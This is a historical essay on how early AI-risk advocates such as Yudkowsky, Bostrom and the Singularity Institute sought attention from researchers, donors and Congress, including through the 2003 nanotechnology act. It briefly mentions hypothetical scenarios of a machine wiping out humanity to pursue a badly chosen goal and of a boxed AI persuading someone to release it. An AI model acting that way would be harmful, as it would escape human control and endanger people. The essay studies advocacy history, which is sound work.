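Scholars apply the term "policy entrepreneur" to very different people. Petridou and colleagues use it for Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky in their chapter on the war in Ukraine. Mintrom illustrates the entrepreneur's attributes with Gandhi, Martin Luther King and President Kennedy, and thinks it reasonable to extend the term to some organizations. Because the term is used so broadly, learning that it also fits Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old with a mailing list, tells us little about him.

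Mintrom says research has converged on a recognizable profile of policy entrepreneurs, and he lists five attributes (ambition, social acuity, credibility, sociability and tenacity), seven skills and five strategies. A review of 229 articles that Petridou and colleagues cite gives this some support, since at least 70% of the articles mentioned framing problems, offering solutions, forging partnerships and networking in government. But Mintrom also says the skills would serve any professional well. A profile that fits most capable managers is little help in identifying policy entrepreneurs, although requiring networking in government would at least exclude the early Singularity Institute.

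Asking people whether they are policy entrepreneurs doesn't help either. In a comment under *A primer on policy entrepreneurs*, Luetjens recalls that the people her team had identified as policy entrepreneurs would never have used the term for themselves and thought they were just doing their jobs.

Another objection is that focusing on individuals overstates their role. Stone (2019), in *Transnational Policy Entrepreneurs and the Cultivation of Influence*, warns that the literature can make the entrepreneur look too "heroic". Petridou and colleagues admit that research often starts with a significant change and works backwards to whoever seems to have caused it. This approach overlooks people who pushed just as hard and failed. Of the 71 articles they found on entrepreneurs and crises, they single out one as a rare account of failure, Patrick Dunleavy's 1990 study of Michael Heseltine, the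 British defence secretary, and the political crisis over the helicopter company Westland.

Their remedy is to compare cases with and without an entrepreneur, and with and without a policy change, while recording what kind of crisis was under way. This would show how often change happens without an entrepreneur and how often entrepreneurs fail. The design is sensible, but they propose it for future research and don't use it in their own six case studies.

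The AI risk advocates are an obvious example of this bias, because few people would study the Singularity Institute of 2000 if its subject had stayed obscure. Comparing them with a contemporary who had different strengths partly corrects for it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a long warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He had the standing in computing that Yudkowsky lacked, and his article got far more attention than anything the institute wrote in its early years. But Joy did not build an organization to keep pressing the case. The comparison gives some support to Kingdon's view that persistence matters most, although two people are too few to settle it.

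Yudkowsky was as persistent in 2002, when very few AI researchers had heard of him, as he was in 2009, when a leading textbook cited him. His persistence therefore can't by itself explain why he gained recognition when he did.

### Riding the wave or making it

Kingdon explained timing by saying that entrepreneurs mostly wait for events they can't control. An interest-group analyst told him that advocates of change were like surfers waiting for the big wave, who have to be ready to paddle when it comes. Skill matters, but it doesn't help without a wave. Petridou and colleagues describe a civil engineer in Sri Lanka, Ranjith Dissanayake, who used the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 to press for changes in building practices. Without the disaster, far fewer people would have wanted his expertise.

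Other accounts give individuals more credit. Brookings says the presence of policy entrepreneurs can open a policy window, as can crises and accidents. Cairney thinks their influence depends on the size of the system. He describes entrepreneurs in a large system as surfers, but thinks that in a small one they can act like Poseidon and move the water themselves. His examples include a Canadian town's emergency management policy with $100,000 in funding, and the London congestion charge, where the mayor was both the policy's advocate and the person who had to be persuaded.

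Cairney's distinction suits the AI case well. Yudkowsky could shape the discussion on his own mailing lists, where he chose the subject and wrote many of the longest contributions. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion website that became an important source of recruits for the institute. AI research was a far larger system, with thousands of people who had never heard of him and whose jobs did not depend on him. From about 2012, advances in neural networks made very capable machines seem less remote to those researchers, but none of the four advocates produced those advances.

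If entrepreneurs can open their own windows, it is easy to explain any success afterward by claiming that a window had opened. Applying Kingdon's theory here would require evidence that researchers or donors had become more receptive for some reason other than the advocates' efforts, and that the advocates then took advantage of the change.

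## What an agenda is for researchers, philosophers and donors

A scientific agenda is the set of problems that a research community treats as worth working on, funding, publishing and hiring for. Interest alone doesn't put a problem on the agenda. Psychologists may enjoy arguing about telepathy, but it is on psychology's agenda only to the extent that journals publish papers about it, grant committees fund experiments and departments hire people who study it.

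Kingdon set a lower bar for the governmental agenda, which includes any subject that officials take seriously. Their attention matters more because they can act on it. The US Congress has 535 voting members, a shared calendar, and votes that bind the losing side. An advocate can find out which committee has a bill, who sits on that committee and when it next meets. In AI research around 2000, thousands of people chose problems largely for themselves, and none could adopt Friendly AI on behalf of the rest.

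### How a research field chooses its problems

In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who had become a philosopher, compares scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Nobody hands out the pieces. Each helper watches what the others have just fitted and looks for a piece that can now go in. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment, and he thought that any central authority directing the work would bring it almost to a halt.

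Scientists have power over one another because they referee each other's papers, advise on grants and choose who gets a university post. Polanyi calls this an authority "established between scientists, not above them". Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can usually judge work in neighbouring specialties. Because the areas they can judge overlap, a common opinion forms across a whole field.

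Advocates therefore face many gatekeepers, which makes it hard to win over a research field all at once, but they also get many chances, so one rejection rarely shuts them out for good. A bill that dies in committee usually has to wait until the next Congress, while a researcher whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal the same week.

Polanyi says the gatekeepers look for plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value depends on accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and how interesting the subject is in itself. A famous name doesn't make a result plausible. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up astonishing amounts of energy when they struck a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but none of them believed the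 result or thought it worth trying to reproduce.

By these standards, Friendly AI was original and very interesting, but most researchers found it implausible, and nobody could give an accurate account of a machine that didn't exist. Rayleigh's case also suggests that Yudkowsky's lack of credentials was only part of his trouble, and that researchers might have ignored a professor with the same message too, though more politely.

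Polanyi opposed central planning in science, which many people in Britain admired in the 1930s and 1940s, so his picture is partly an ideal. He also set aside industrial and government laboratories, where a manager can tell people what to work on. That omission matters here because the Singularity Institute approached companies as well as professors.

Sociologists have paid less attention than one might expect to how scientists choose problems. In *The Other Merton Thesis*, Harriet Zuckerman (2008) argues that readers of Robert Merton's classic book on science in seventeenth-century England have focused on what he wrote about Puritanism and neglected what he wrote about problem choice. She had been writing about problem choice since 1978, and she and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg later studied a problem that scientists left alone for decades.

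Lederberg and Edward Tatum discovered in 1946 that bacteria can recombine their genes, a form of sex. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, argue that someone could in principle have made the discovery by 1908. But bacteriologists had classified bacteria as organisms that reproduce only by splitting, and they blamed apparent variation on contaminated samples. They were also mostly interested in disease, while geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring they could easily observe.

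Zuckerman and Lederberg conclude that scientists tend to neglect problems that seem unimportant or unfeasible, or that don't fit an existing discipline. Those who take on risky problems are mainly well-established scientists, whose careers can survive a failure, and marginal people who don't yet need many publications. Lederberg was a medical student with no thesis to finish, and Tatum had plenty of other projects. This is a single case, and Lederberg made the discovery himself, although he and Zuckerman checked his memories against documents of the time.

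Machine benevolence had all these handicaps in 2001. Most AI researchers thought it a distant concern, nobody knew how to begin, and it lay somewhere between computer science and moral philosophy. Yudkowsky had the freedom of a marginal person but no experiment. Lederberg, by contrast, arrived in Tatum's laboratory in March 1946, observed recombination by early May and presented it to a scientific meeting in July. A field can evidently move within months when someone brings it a result others can check.

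### AI researchers

University researchers consider referees, grant committees and future employers when they decide what to work on. In a company, whoever runs the project can decide for everyone on it. The Singularity Institute came closest to success with a company.

Webmind was a commercial project to build a general artificial intelligence. By October 2000, its chief technology officer, Ben Goertzel, had read one of Yudkowsky's designs and was exchanging comments with him on a mailing list. In a message that month, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that Goertzel expected an AI to become more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or at least persuade him that designers should prepare for a sudden leap.

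Yudkowsky then visited the company, and Goertzel asked for a paper on how to make Webmind Friendly using its existing architecture. Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list that he had dropped everything and delivered one, with diagrams, in about a week. Webmind went out of business soon afterward. Goertzel could have changed the design of one real system, while no university researcher could have changed how the whole field designed its systems. But other projects would not have had to follow Webmind's example.

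Yudkowsky had less success with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who heard him talk about Friendly AI at a Foresight Institute gathering in 2000. Minsky was already worried, and remarked that a machine asked to prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them interfering. Bostrom published a similar example two years later. The Foresight Institute also relayed a press report that Minsky was encouraging AI experts to take part in its work.

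But Yudkowsky thought Minsky's understanding of the problem was primitive, and by October he had "written him off". This is only Yudkowsky's account, and he added that Minsky didn't seem interested in discussing the matter with anyone. Still, a lobbyist would be unlikely to give up so soon on an important committee chairman who was half persuaded.

Most academics didn't engage with the details enough to disagree about them. For *Making HAL Your Pal*, a *Wired* article, McCullagh (2001) asked researchers about Yudkowsky's long treatise on Friendly AI. One well-known researcher, unnamed in the article, replied, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of a leading AI journal, said he wasn't concerned at all. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that making it friendly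 would be relatively easy.

Two comments to a journalist are too few to show what researchers in general thought, but Halevy gave a real reason for leaving the problem until later. If benevolence is the easy part, researchers should spend their time on intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the opposite, and neither man had a working system to prove his view.

The demand for code was more awkward. Yudkowsky (2001), in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, replied that the institute had no code because it lacked the money to write any, and was already begging people for funds. The published version of *Creating Friendly AI* carried endorsements from Goertzel and Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who chaired the Foresight Institute. Both were already sympathetic, so their praise probably did little to reassure a sceptical computer science department.

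McCullagh also reported that Yudkowsky hoped his guidelines would become the equivalent of the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines, which included the principle that only companies that accepted the rules should receive nanotech hardware. The Singularity Institute had nothing to withhold from an AI project that ignored it.

Leading AI researchers gave the subject sustained attention in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members including the chairs, among them Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

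The panel's terms of reference called for "a review and response" to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. They cited I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the idea of the singularity, but mentioned neither the Singularity Institute nor Bostrom. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) noted that the panel had no members from machine ethics, the small field that studies how to give machines moral rules.

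The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described the panel's overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and equally about a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that dealt with these fears suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and directing their attention to nearer problems.

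The panellists nevertheless agreed that more research on verifying how complex systems will behave would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that technical work could show how likely one was. This gave the advocates a small opening, since they had wanted researchers to treat the behaviour of advanced machines as a technical problem.

The chairs had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, or splicing genes from different organisms. But they stressed that the biologists had a powerful new technique and had recently paused some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly described progress as rather disappointing. Anyone who thought progress was disappointing would see little reason to change course.

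The panel had no decision to make, whereas in government this much attention from 25 prominent people might well have come before one. It could recommend research on verification, but other people would have to choose to do it and find funding. The organizers of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a major meeting in the field, gave the panel an hour that July for an invited session, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). This put the fear of losing control of AI on a conference programme, though most of the researchers presenting it were sceptical.

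In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the warnings came from outside AI and struck people as too alarmist. About five years after the panel, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. If he is right, the field's own results did more to persuade them than the advocates did. In the meantime, the panel's report had reappeared as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), a chapter in a scholarly book on the singularity to which the institute's researchers also contributed.

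### Funding agencies and professional societies

Science has more leadership than Polanyi suggests. Funding agencies announce priorities and back them with money, and professional societies hold conferences and convene panels like Horvitz's. These bodies arguably give science something like a governmental agenda.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how scientists respond when an agency offers money for work on a chosen topic. He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to switch even to a slightly different topic. The American Economic Association, summarizing his study, says that scientists respond much more to calls close to their existing work.

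Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them. An agency can therefore change what a field works on if it is willing to pay. His data come from medical research, and the costs may differ in computing.

Polanyi gives an example of a learned society trying to steer research. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry. A year later the Society sent the universities a letter with a few recommendations, including one for a strong school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi was then professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, and he says nobody there ever told him about the letter. He had opposed the exercise from the start, so he is not a neutral witness,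 but he was well placed to notice whether anything changed.

Horvitz's panel had a longer-lasting result, a permanent programme at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel led him to propose the programme, which Stanford accepted in June 2014. A standing committee would arrange a major study of AI and society every five years. Loss of control was one of 18 suggested topics. Horvitz thought research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or suggest how to make them less likely. He wanted people to address the anxieties even if they were unwarranted.

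A society or university can thus keep a subject in front of researchers for decades. But an item on Horvitz's list, unlike a bill awaiting a vote, doesn't require anyone to act. A funding agency is closer to what Kingdon studied because it has officials, a budget and deadlines. His theory could explain why such an agency starts a programme, as it does for the genome project, but it would be much less useful for explaining whether scientists then want to join.

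### Philosophers

A philosopher can start work on an interesting argument immediately, without a laboratory or a grant. But publishing a paper in a journal often takes a year or more, and a subject becomes an established part of philosophy only when others reply and departments begin to hire for it. Philosophers will consider very strange conclusions if the premises look plausible and the reasoning is clear enough to criticize.

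Most of Bostrom's early papers on the future appeared at the edge of philosophy, in publications few philosophers would ordinarily have read. "How Long Before Superintelligence?" came out in 1998 in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*. "Existential Risks" followed in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, until recently the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The journal belonged to the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded. A short paper on the ethics of superintelligence appeared in 2003 in a conference volume on systems research and cybernetics.

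He had more success in 2003 with "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", which appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, a leading general journal. He argued that at least one of three things is very likely true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of them choose to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The journal printed a reply by the philosopher Brian Weatherson within the year.

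The form of the papers probably explains the difference as much as the journals do. A philosopher could accept or reject a particular step in the simulation argument, but "Existential Risks" relied mostly on rough judgements of likelihood, so a critic could do little more than offer different ones. In 2003 Bostrom also published "Astronomical Waste" in *Utilitas*, a journal of moral philosophy. It argued that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should care more about reducing the risk of extinction than about speeding up progress. Philosophers could now discuss why extinction would be so bad without forming an opinion about machines.

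Academic philosophers took longer to discuss the danger from AI itself. David Chalmers, among the best-known philosophers of mind, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and the journal later printed a large set of replies. Chalmers remarked that the subject had received little academic attention, and said that an invitation to the Singularity Institute's 2009 Summit had led him to think about it further.

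Chalmers was established enough to take up an odd problem without harming his career, as Zuckerman and Lederberg would expect. The Singularity Institute was quick to claim some credit. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists him as one of three conference speakers who had gone on to produce work relevant to its mission. So a philosopher's attention, which in principle requires no money, came partly through a conference.

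### Donors

A private donor can decide alone and send the money the same day. In its May 2004 bulletin, the Singularity Institute thanked nine donors for roughly $9,000 in gifts in March and April, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. Five people gave a total of $280 a month, and three of them gave $10 each.

The same bulletin set out the terms of the $10,000 challenge grant. The institute first needed larger donors to pledge the money. It would then have 90 days to raise gifts from other people, which the larger donors would match. The first pledge was for $2,000.

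Thiel, a co-founder of the online payments company PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations made to the institute between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. According to Timelines, other donors gave enough to claim the full match, so the institute raised about $200,000 in two months. Thiel joined its board of advisers before the appeal ended.

Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a 2006 post on a life-extension blog, gave much of the credit for winning Thiel's support to Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director. Emerson wrote in to correct this, saying Thiel had become involved partly because he was very impressed by the institute's vision and objectives, and especially by Yudkowsky's work. Emerson had an interest in saying so, but his account is believable. Thiel could back Yudkowsky's ideas on his own judgement, whatever AI researchers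 thought of them.

The institute's income grew over the decade, although these figures are for single appeals and not whole years. In 2009 it survived the theft of $118,803 by two former employees, a larger sum than Thiel's entire matching offer. In the winter of 2010–11 Evans, who had given $7,000 in 2004, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who created Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. By August 2011 the institute was planning how it would use an extra $500,000 a year if it could raise it, beginning with two more full-time researchers.

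Donors sometimes found the institute through channels outside academic publishing. In 2010, Yudkowsky began publishing online a Harry Potter story in which Harry has learned scientific reasoning. Timelines reports that several of the institute's larger donors first came across it through this story.

The Singularity Summits helped the institute with both money and reputation. Emerson insisted that the first, in May 2006, was Stanford's event, organized by the university's Symbolic Systems Program with the institute as a co-sponsor. Stanford's name was worth more to the institute than credit for organizing it. The Summit became annual, and the institute could now invite researchers to its own conference instead of waiting to be invited to theirs. By 2011 it drew about 1,000 people and was beginning to make a profit. Its speakers had included Peter Norvig, co-author of the textbook that cited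 Yudkowsky in 2009, though it isn't clear whether his appearance had anything to do with the citation.

Some potential donors wanted more than an inspiring idea. GiveWell (2010), which advises donors on where their money will do the most good, published a post whose author thought AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell spoke to the institute's staff in February 2011, and in May 2012 he explained publicly why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. This fits Kingdon's separation of problems from proposals rather well, since GiveWell took the problem seriously but rejected the institute's way of dealing with it.

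### How closely donors resemble officials

Donors are the closest counterpart to Kingdon's officials because a single donor's decision can make something happen. Thiel's offer had an amount, a deadline and a result that anyone could check, as a vote on a budget does. Karnofsky's refusal was as easy to recognize. An advocate could also find out who the donors were and what they wanted, which is much harder to do with a field of strangers.

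Of the three groups, AI researchers least resemble officials. When Russell and Norvig mentioned Friendly AI in their textbook, many students could read about it, but no department had to hire anyone to study it. Goertzel is a partial exception because he directed his own project. Philosophers are more like researchers than donors. Chalmers could take up the singularity without permission, but the subject could not gain much standing until an editor published his paper and colleagues responded to it.

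Donors differ from officials in ways that matter to Kingdon's theory. Congress spends public money and can make rules that everyone must obey, while Thiel committed only his own money. Elections and changes of administration also explain much of the timing in Kingdon's cases, and Thiel faced neither. He was able to give because he had a private fortune, and he seems to have been willing because he admired Yudkowsky's work, but neither is much like what Kingdon calls the national mood.

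Donors watch one another, which gives them a little of the mutual adjustment that Polanyi saw among scientists. According to the Fight Aging! post, Thiel's support would carry great weight with other rich people. But they could give to the institute or decline to, whether or not they agreed with him.

Thiel's money also paid for people who already believed in Friendly AI to keep working, but it could not make another AI project follow the institute's guidelines. An advocate whose programme is approved by an official often has most of what they wanted, whereas Yudkowsky, even with Thiel's funding, still had to persuade the researchers.

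## Whether there was a bill, an agency or a policy window

Thiel's money could keep the advocates working, but they mostly left governments alone, even though a government could have put conditions on other people's AI research. One possible reason is that there was no law to control AI that they could try to influence. But in December 2003 President Bush signed a nanotechnology act that told federal agencies to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". A congressman who thought intelligence more explosive than nuclear fusion had pressed for language of this kind.

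### From *Wired* to the House Science Committee

In his April 2000 *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, a course he called relinquishment.

His warning reached Congress through nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Congress was already funding this one of Joy's three technologies through the federal National Nanotechnology Initiative. The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), a report on H.R. 766, shows that the initiative's budget request grew from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004. The bill's sponsors wanted to give the programme a permanent basis in law.

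The committee held a hearing on the bill's ethical side on 9 April 2003. The hearing charter, a briefing paper printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), quotes Joy's claim that these technologies were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". It says that many experts had dismissed this as science fiction, but that his article had started a debate. It also says that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which intelligent swarms of tiny robots threaten humanity, brought Joy's concerns to a wider public.

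A mention in a briefing paper suggests that somebody thought members should know about the article, but this is much weaker than evidence that the article changed a vote. Joy's influence on the person who mattered most, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was probably indirect. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) traced Sherman's questions to warnings by "writers such as Crichton and by scientists".

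Supporters of nanotechnology had their own reason to welcome talk of ethics. Several members brought up nuclear power and genetically modified crops, whose developers had handled public resistance badly. In its report, the committee predicted that studying the risks early would increase public support for nanotechnology, so a clause about frightening possibilities could appeal to people who wanted the research to go faster.

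### Sherman's question

Four witnesses testified. Ray Kurzweil was an inventor who wrote popular books on intelligent machines. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a centre at Rice University that studied how nanoparticles behave in the body and the environment. Langdon Winner was a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, where Bostrom had presented his paper on existential risk two years earlier.

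The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, asked each witness for the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology. Kurzweil named machines that copy themselves, Colvin near-term harm to health and the environment, and Winner irreversible harm in general. Peterson, the witness closest to the AI risk advocates, asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing (building large objects atom by atom) was feasible. Her written statement to the congressional committee listed accidents, economic disruption, unequal access and deliberate abuse as the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but left out superhuman AI.

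Sherman did bring the subject up, comparing the arrival of a higher intelligence to the Neanderthals' first sight of Cro-Magnon humans. He pointed out that the need to control nuclear weapons had come less than a decade after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Then he asked how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond any known human one. Kurzweil said 26 and Colvin said 45. Winner answered, "Actually, I hope never." Peterson said 25 to 30 and was surprised that the question had come up there.

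These were guesses made on the spot, and only Kurzweil had a background in AI. Colvin said later in the hearing that such possibilities were too distant to study with much accuracy. Sherman nevertheless treated the answers as important. He told a technology conference in *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), a speech he updated in 2013, that the experts' consensus had been roughly 25 years, although only two of the four had given an answer close to that.

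The question also reached the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its summary of the session, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), describes Sherman as asking when artificial intelligence would surpass human intelligence. The agency was due to receive the largest share of the nanotechnology money and also funded much of the academic AI research in the United States.

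### The amendments and the act

The committee met to amend the bill on 1 May, 22 days after the hearing. Members offered 18 amendments, of which the committee adopted 12 and rejected two, while their sponsors withdrew the other four. Three of Sherman's proposals concerned machine intelligence or the money to study it:

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Research on ethical concerns must cover the possible development of nonhuman intelligence | Adopted by voice vote |
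| The National Academy of Sciences must study the need for safety standards, including for nanotechnology used to develop AI | Adopted by voice vote |
| At least 5% of the programme's money must go to research on societal and ethical questions (with Chris Bell of Texas) | Rejected by voice vote |

The bill authorized about $2.36 billion over three years, so a 5% share would have been about $118 million. Most of that would surely have gone to subjects such as the toxicity of nanoparticles, but even 1% of it would have been over a hundred times the $10,000 that the Singularity Institute hoped to have matched in 2004. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), members argued about whether fixing an amount was wise.

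The House Committee on Science said in its 2003 report that the research should address technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". The House passed the bill on 7 May 2003 by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's legislative summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

The bill that became law was the Senate companion, S. 189. According to a second summary, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, the Senate passed an amended version on 18 November, the House agreed by voice vote two days later, and the president signed it on 3 December.

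The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) requires the national programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns are considered as nanotechnology is developed. Its two examples are the potential use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop AI beyond human capacity.

"Artificial intelligence" is clearer than "nonhuman intelligence", but the final clause covers AI only where nanotechnology helps to produce it. Yudkowsky worried mainly about a program that improved its own design, which might need no nanotechnology beyond that used in ordinary computer chips. A cautious official could reasonably have decided that most of his argument fell outside the act.

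### What the agencies did

The act required the National Science and Technology Council, a group of senior federal officials, to oversee the programme and report each year on spending for ethical and societal work. An advisory panel had to assess whether the programme was dealing adequately with ethical and societal concerns. The National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, had to do a one-time study of the need for standards or guidelines for responsible development, and the act listed AI among six subjects for the study to cover.

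Fisher and Mahajan (2006) examined the act soon after it passed. In *Contradictory intent?*, they point out that the phrase about considering these concerns doesn't settle who should consider them, with what authority or to what end. They found the mention of superhuman AI "surprisingly specific" and offered two readings. It could be a sensible precaution against an unlikely but very grave outcome, or an empty concession meant to calm people whom legislators thought irrational. They thought critics could cite the defeat of the 5% amendment as a sign of the more cynical reading. But they also quoted John Marburger, the president's science adviser, who saw the act's ethical provisions as a sign of extraordinary congressional interest.

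The outcome of the mandatory study supports the cynics. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeated the instruction to cover AI. But in the preface to *A Matter of Size* (2006), the 23-member committee said it had decided that assessing the need for standards on such topics would be "premature and speculative at best". It grouped AI with subjects popularized by science fiction and turned to what it called real risks, mostly to health, safety and the environment. It did so even though its members included Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation, an enthusiast for ambitious technology who would co-found Singularity University with Kurzweil in 2008.

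Other parts of the ethics programme did more. NSF funded two university centres on nanotechnology and society in 2005, and in 2008 the one at Arizona State University ran citizens' panels on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Enhancement, the other example in the clause, therefore got some public discussion. Roco (2023), who had helped lead the initiative from the start, describes its approach to societal effects as "anticipatory governance" in a retrospective on its first 20 years.

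The duty to consider superhuman AI remained in law after most of the people involved had lost interest in it. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains that the act's funding authorizations for the agencies ended in 2008, but many of its provisions have no expiry date. Congress kept the clause, in section 7501 of title 15 of the US Code, when it amended the act in 2022. PCAST (2023), the president's council of science advisers, recommended ending or substantially revising the whole act because nanotechnology was by then well established.

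### What there was to aim at

When the advocates began, no bill about the danger of AI to human survival was before Congress, and the 2003 act was not about that danger either. It imposed no rules on AI research or projects. Anyone who wanted regulation would have had to find a sponsor for a new bill.

A bill that could carry the subject is a different matter, because H.R. 766 did carry it. It was also an easy bill to add to. At the end of the April hearing, the presiding member asked the witnesses for suggestions to guide the committee's amendments. An advocate who knew any of the witnesses, or had simply read that Sherman was interested, could have sent in a paragraph. Peterson's experience shows what was possible. She asked for a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing, and three weeks later the committee adopted an amendment by David Wu of Oregon that required one. (The final act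 narrowed this to a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, so she got less than she had wanted.)

From December 2003, some agencies also had a legal duty to consider superhuman AI, at least where nanotechnology was involved. Earlier, NSF had invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology for the 2001 fiscal year, but it received few and funded none, according to the charter in the record of the House Committee on Science. An academic such as Bostrom could in principle have applied, but his chances would have been poor. The same passage says that proposals from social scientists had to compete with those from physics and engineering, and that NSF's review committees included no social scientists.

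So the advocates had no opening to get AI regulated, but they did have one to seek public money or official attention for research on the problem. That opening was relevant to Bostrom, who had called for more research in his 2002 paper. The Singularity Institute had its own reasons for avoiding legislation, and Hibbard attacked those reasons in the same year that Congress passed the act.

### Spillover

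Kingdon noticed that a policy window for one subject often makes a window for a similar subject more likely, and he called this spillover. After Congress deregulated passenger airlines in 1978, for instance, reformers made much the same case about trucking and railways, which Congress largely deregulated in 1980. Such a success establishes a principle that people can cite later. Politicians also see that they can win credit this way, and the coalition behind the first change can move on to the next subject.

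Spillover helps explain how ethics got into the nanotechnology act. The Human Genome Project had set aside part of its budget for ethical, legal and social research since 1990, and the House committee called its own programme analogous. Kurzweil told the hearing that Congress should again reserve 3% to 5% for such research. The act adopted the principle without guaranteeing a share of the money.

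Spillover from nanotechnology to AI is much harder to find. In the next few years, nobody cited the 2003 clause as a precedent for a programme on AI itself, and Sherman and Bell did not gather allies for a second attempt, though Kingdon's idea would lead us to expect one or the other. One explanation is that the act established a principle about nanotechnology, with AI only as an example. Another is that the airline reformers could point to falling fares, whereas the AI clause had produced a study that left AI out.

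### Who acted as the entrepreneur

Sherman fits Kingdon's description better than anyone else in this episode. His seat on the committee gave him the claim to a hearing that Yudkowsky lacked. He was also persistent, and in his later speech he called engineered intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He said he had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to design computers that would be as useful as possible without becoming self-aware, or at least without ambition.

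He had reached some of the advocates' conclusions. He rejected the idea that an intelligent computer would be harmless inside a box, because he expected someone would help it in return for a good stock tip. Yudkowsky had run his AI box experiments to challenge the same belief.

Sherman and the advocates disagreed about where the danger came from. Sherman took comfort from the possibility that a computer might never have ambition, by which he meant a survival instinct together with a desire to affect the world. He told The Hill in 2003 that genetic engineers worried him in a way computer scientists did not, because genetic engineers started with living material that was already ambitious. Bostrom's example of a machine that destroys humanity while solving a mathematical problem counters this reasoning, because the machine needs only a badly chosen goal and the power to pursue it, not a survival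 instinct. Sherman was a sympathetic legislator, but the advocates had already argued in print against his main reason for reassurance.

Nothing in the newspaper accounts of Sherman's motives suggests that the Singularity Institute or Bostrom influenced him. Joy and Kurzweil supplied ideas, as I. J. Good had earlier, and Peterson was a policy entrepreneur for molecular manufacturing. The episode supports Kingdon's theory as an account of Congress, since a well-placed member attached a favourite subject to a bill that was already moving. But the AI risk advocates had no visible part in it, so it is no evidence that the theory explains what they achieved.

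### Whether one clause makes a window

A sceptic can say that the clause was too slight to show that any policy window existed. The committee adopted two-thirds of the amendments that members offered, so acceptance was easy to win. Sherman lost when he asked for something that would cost money. The clause banned nothing, and the one body specifically instructed to study AI said openly that it would not. It is doubtful that policy on AI changed at all.

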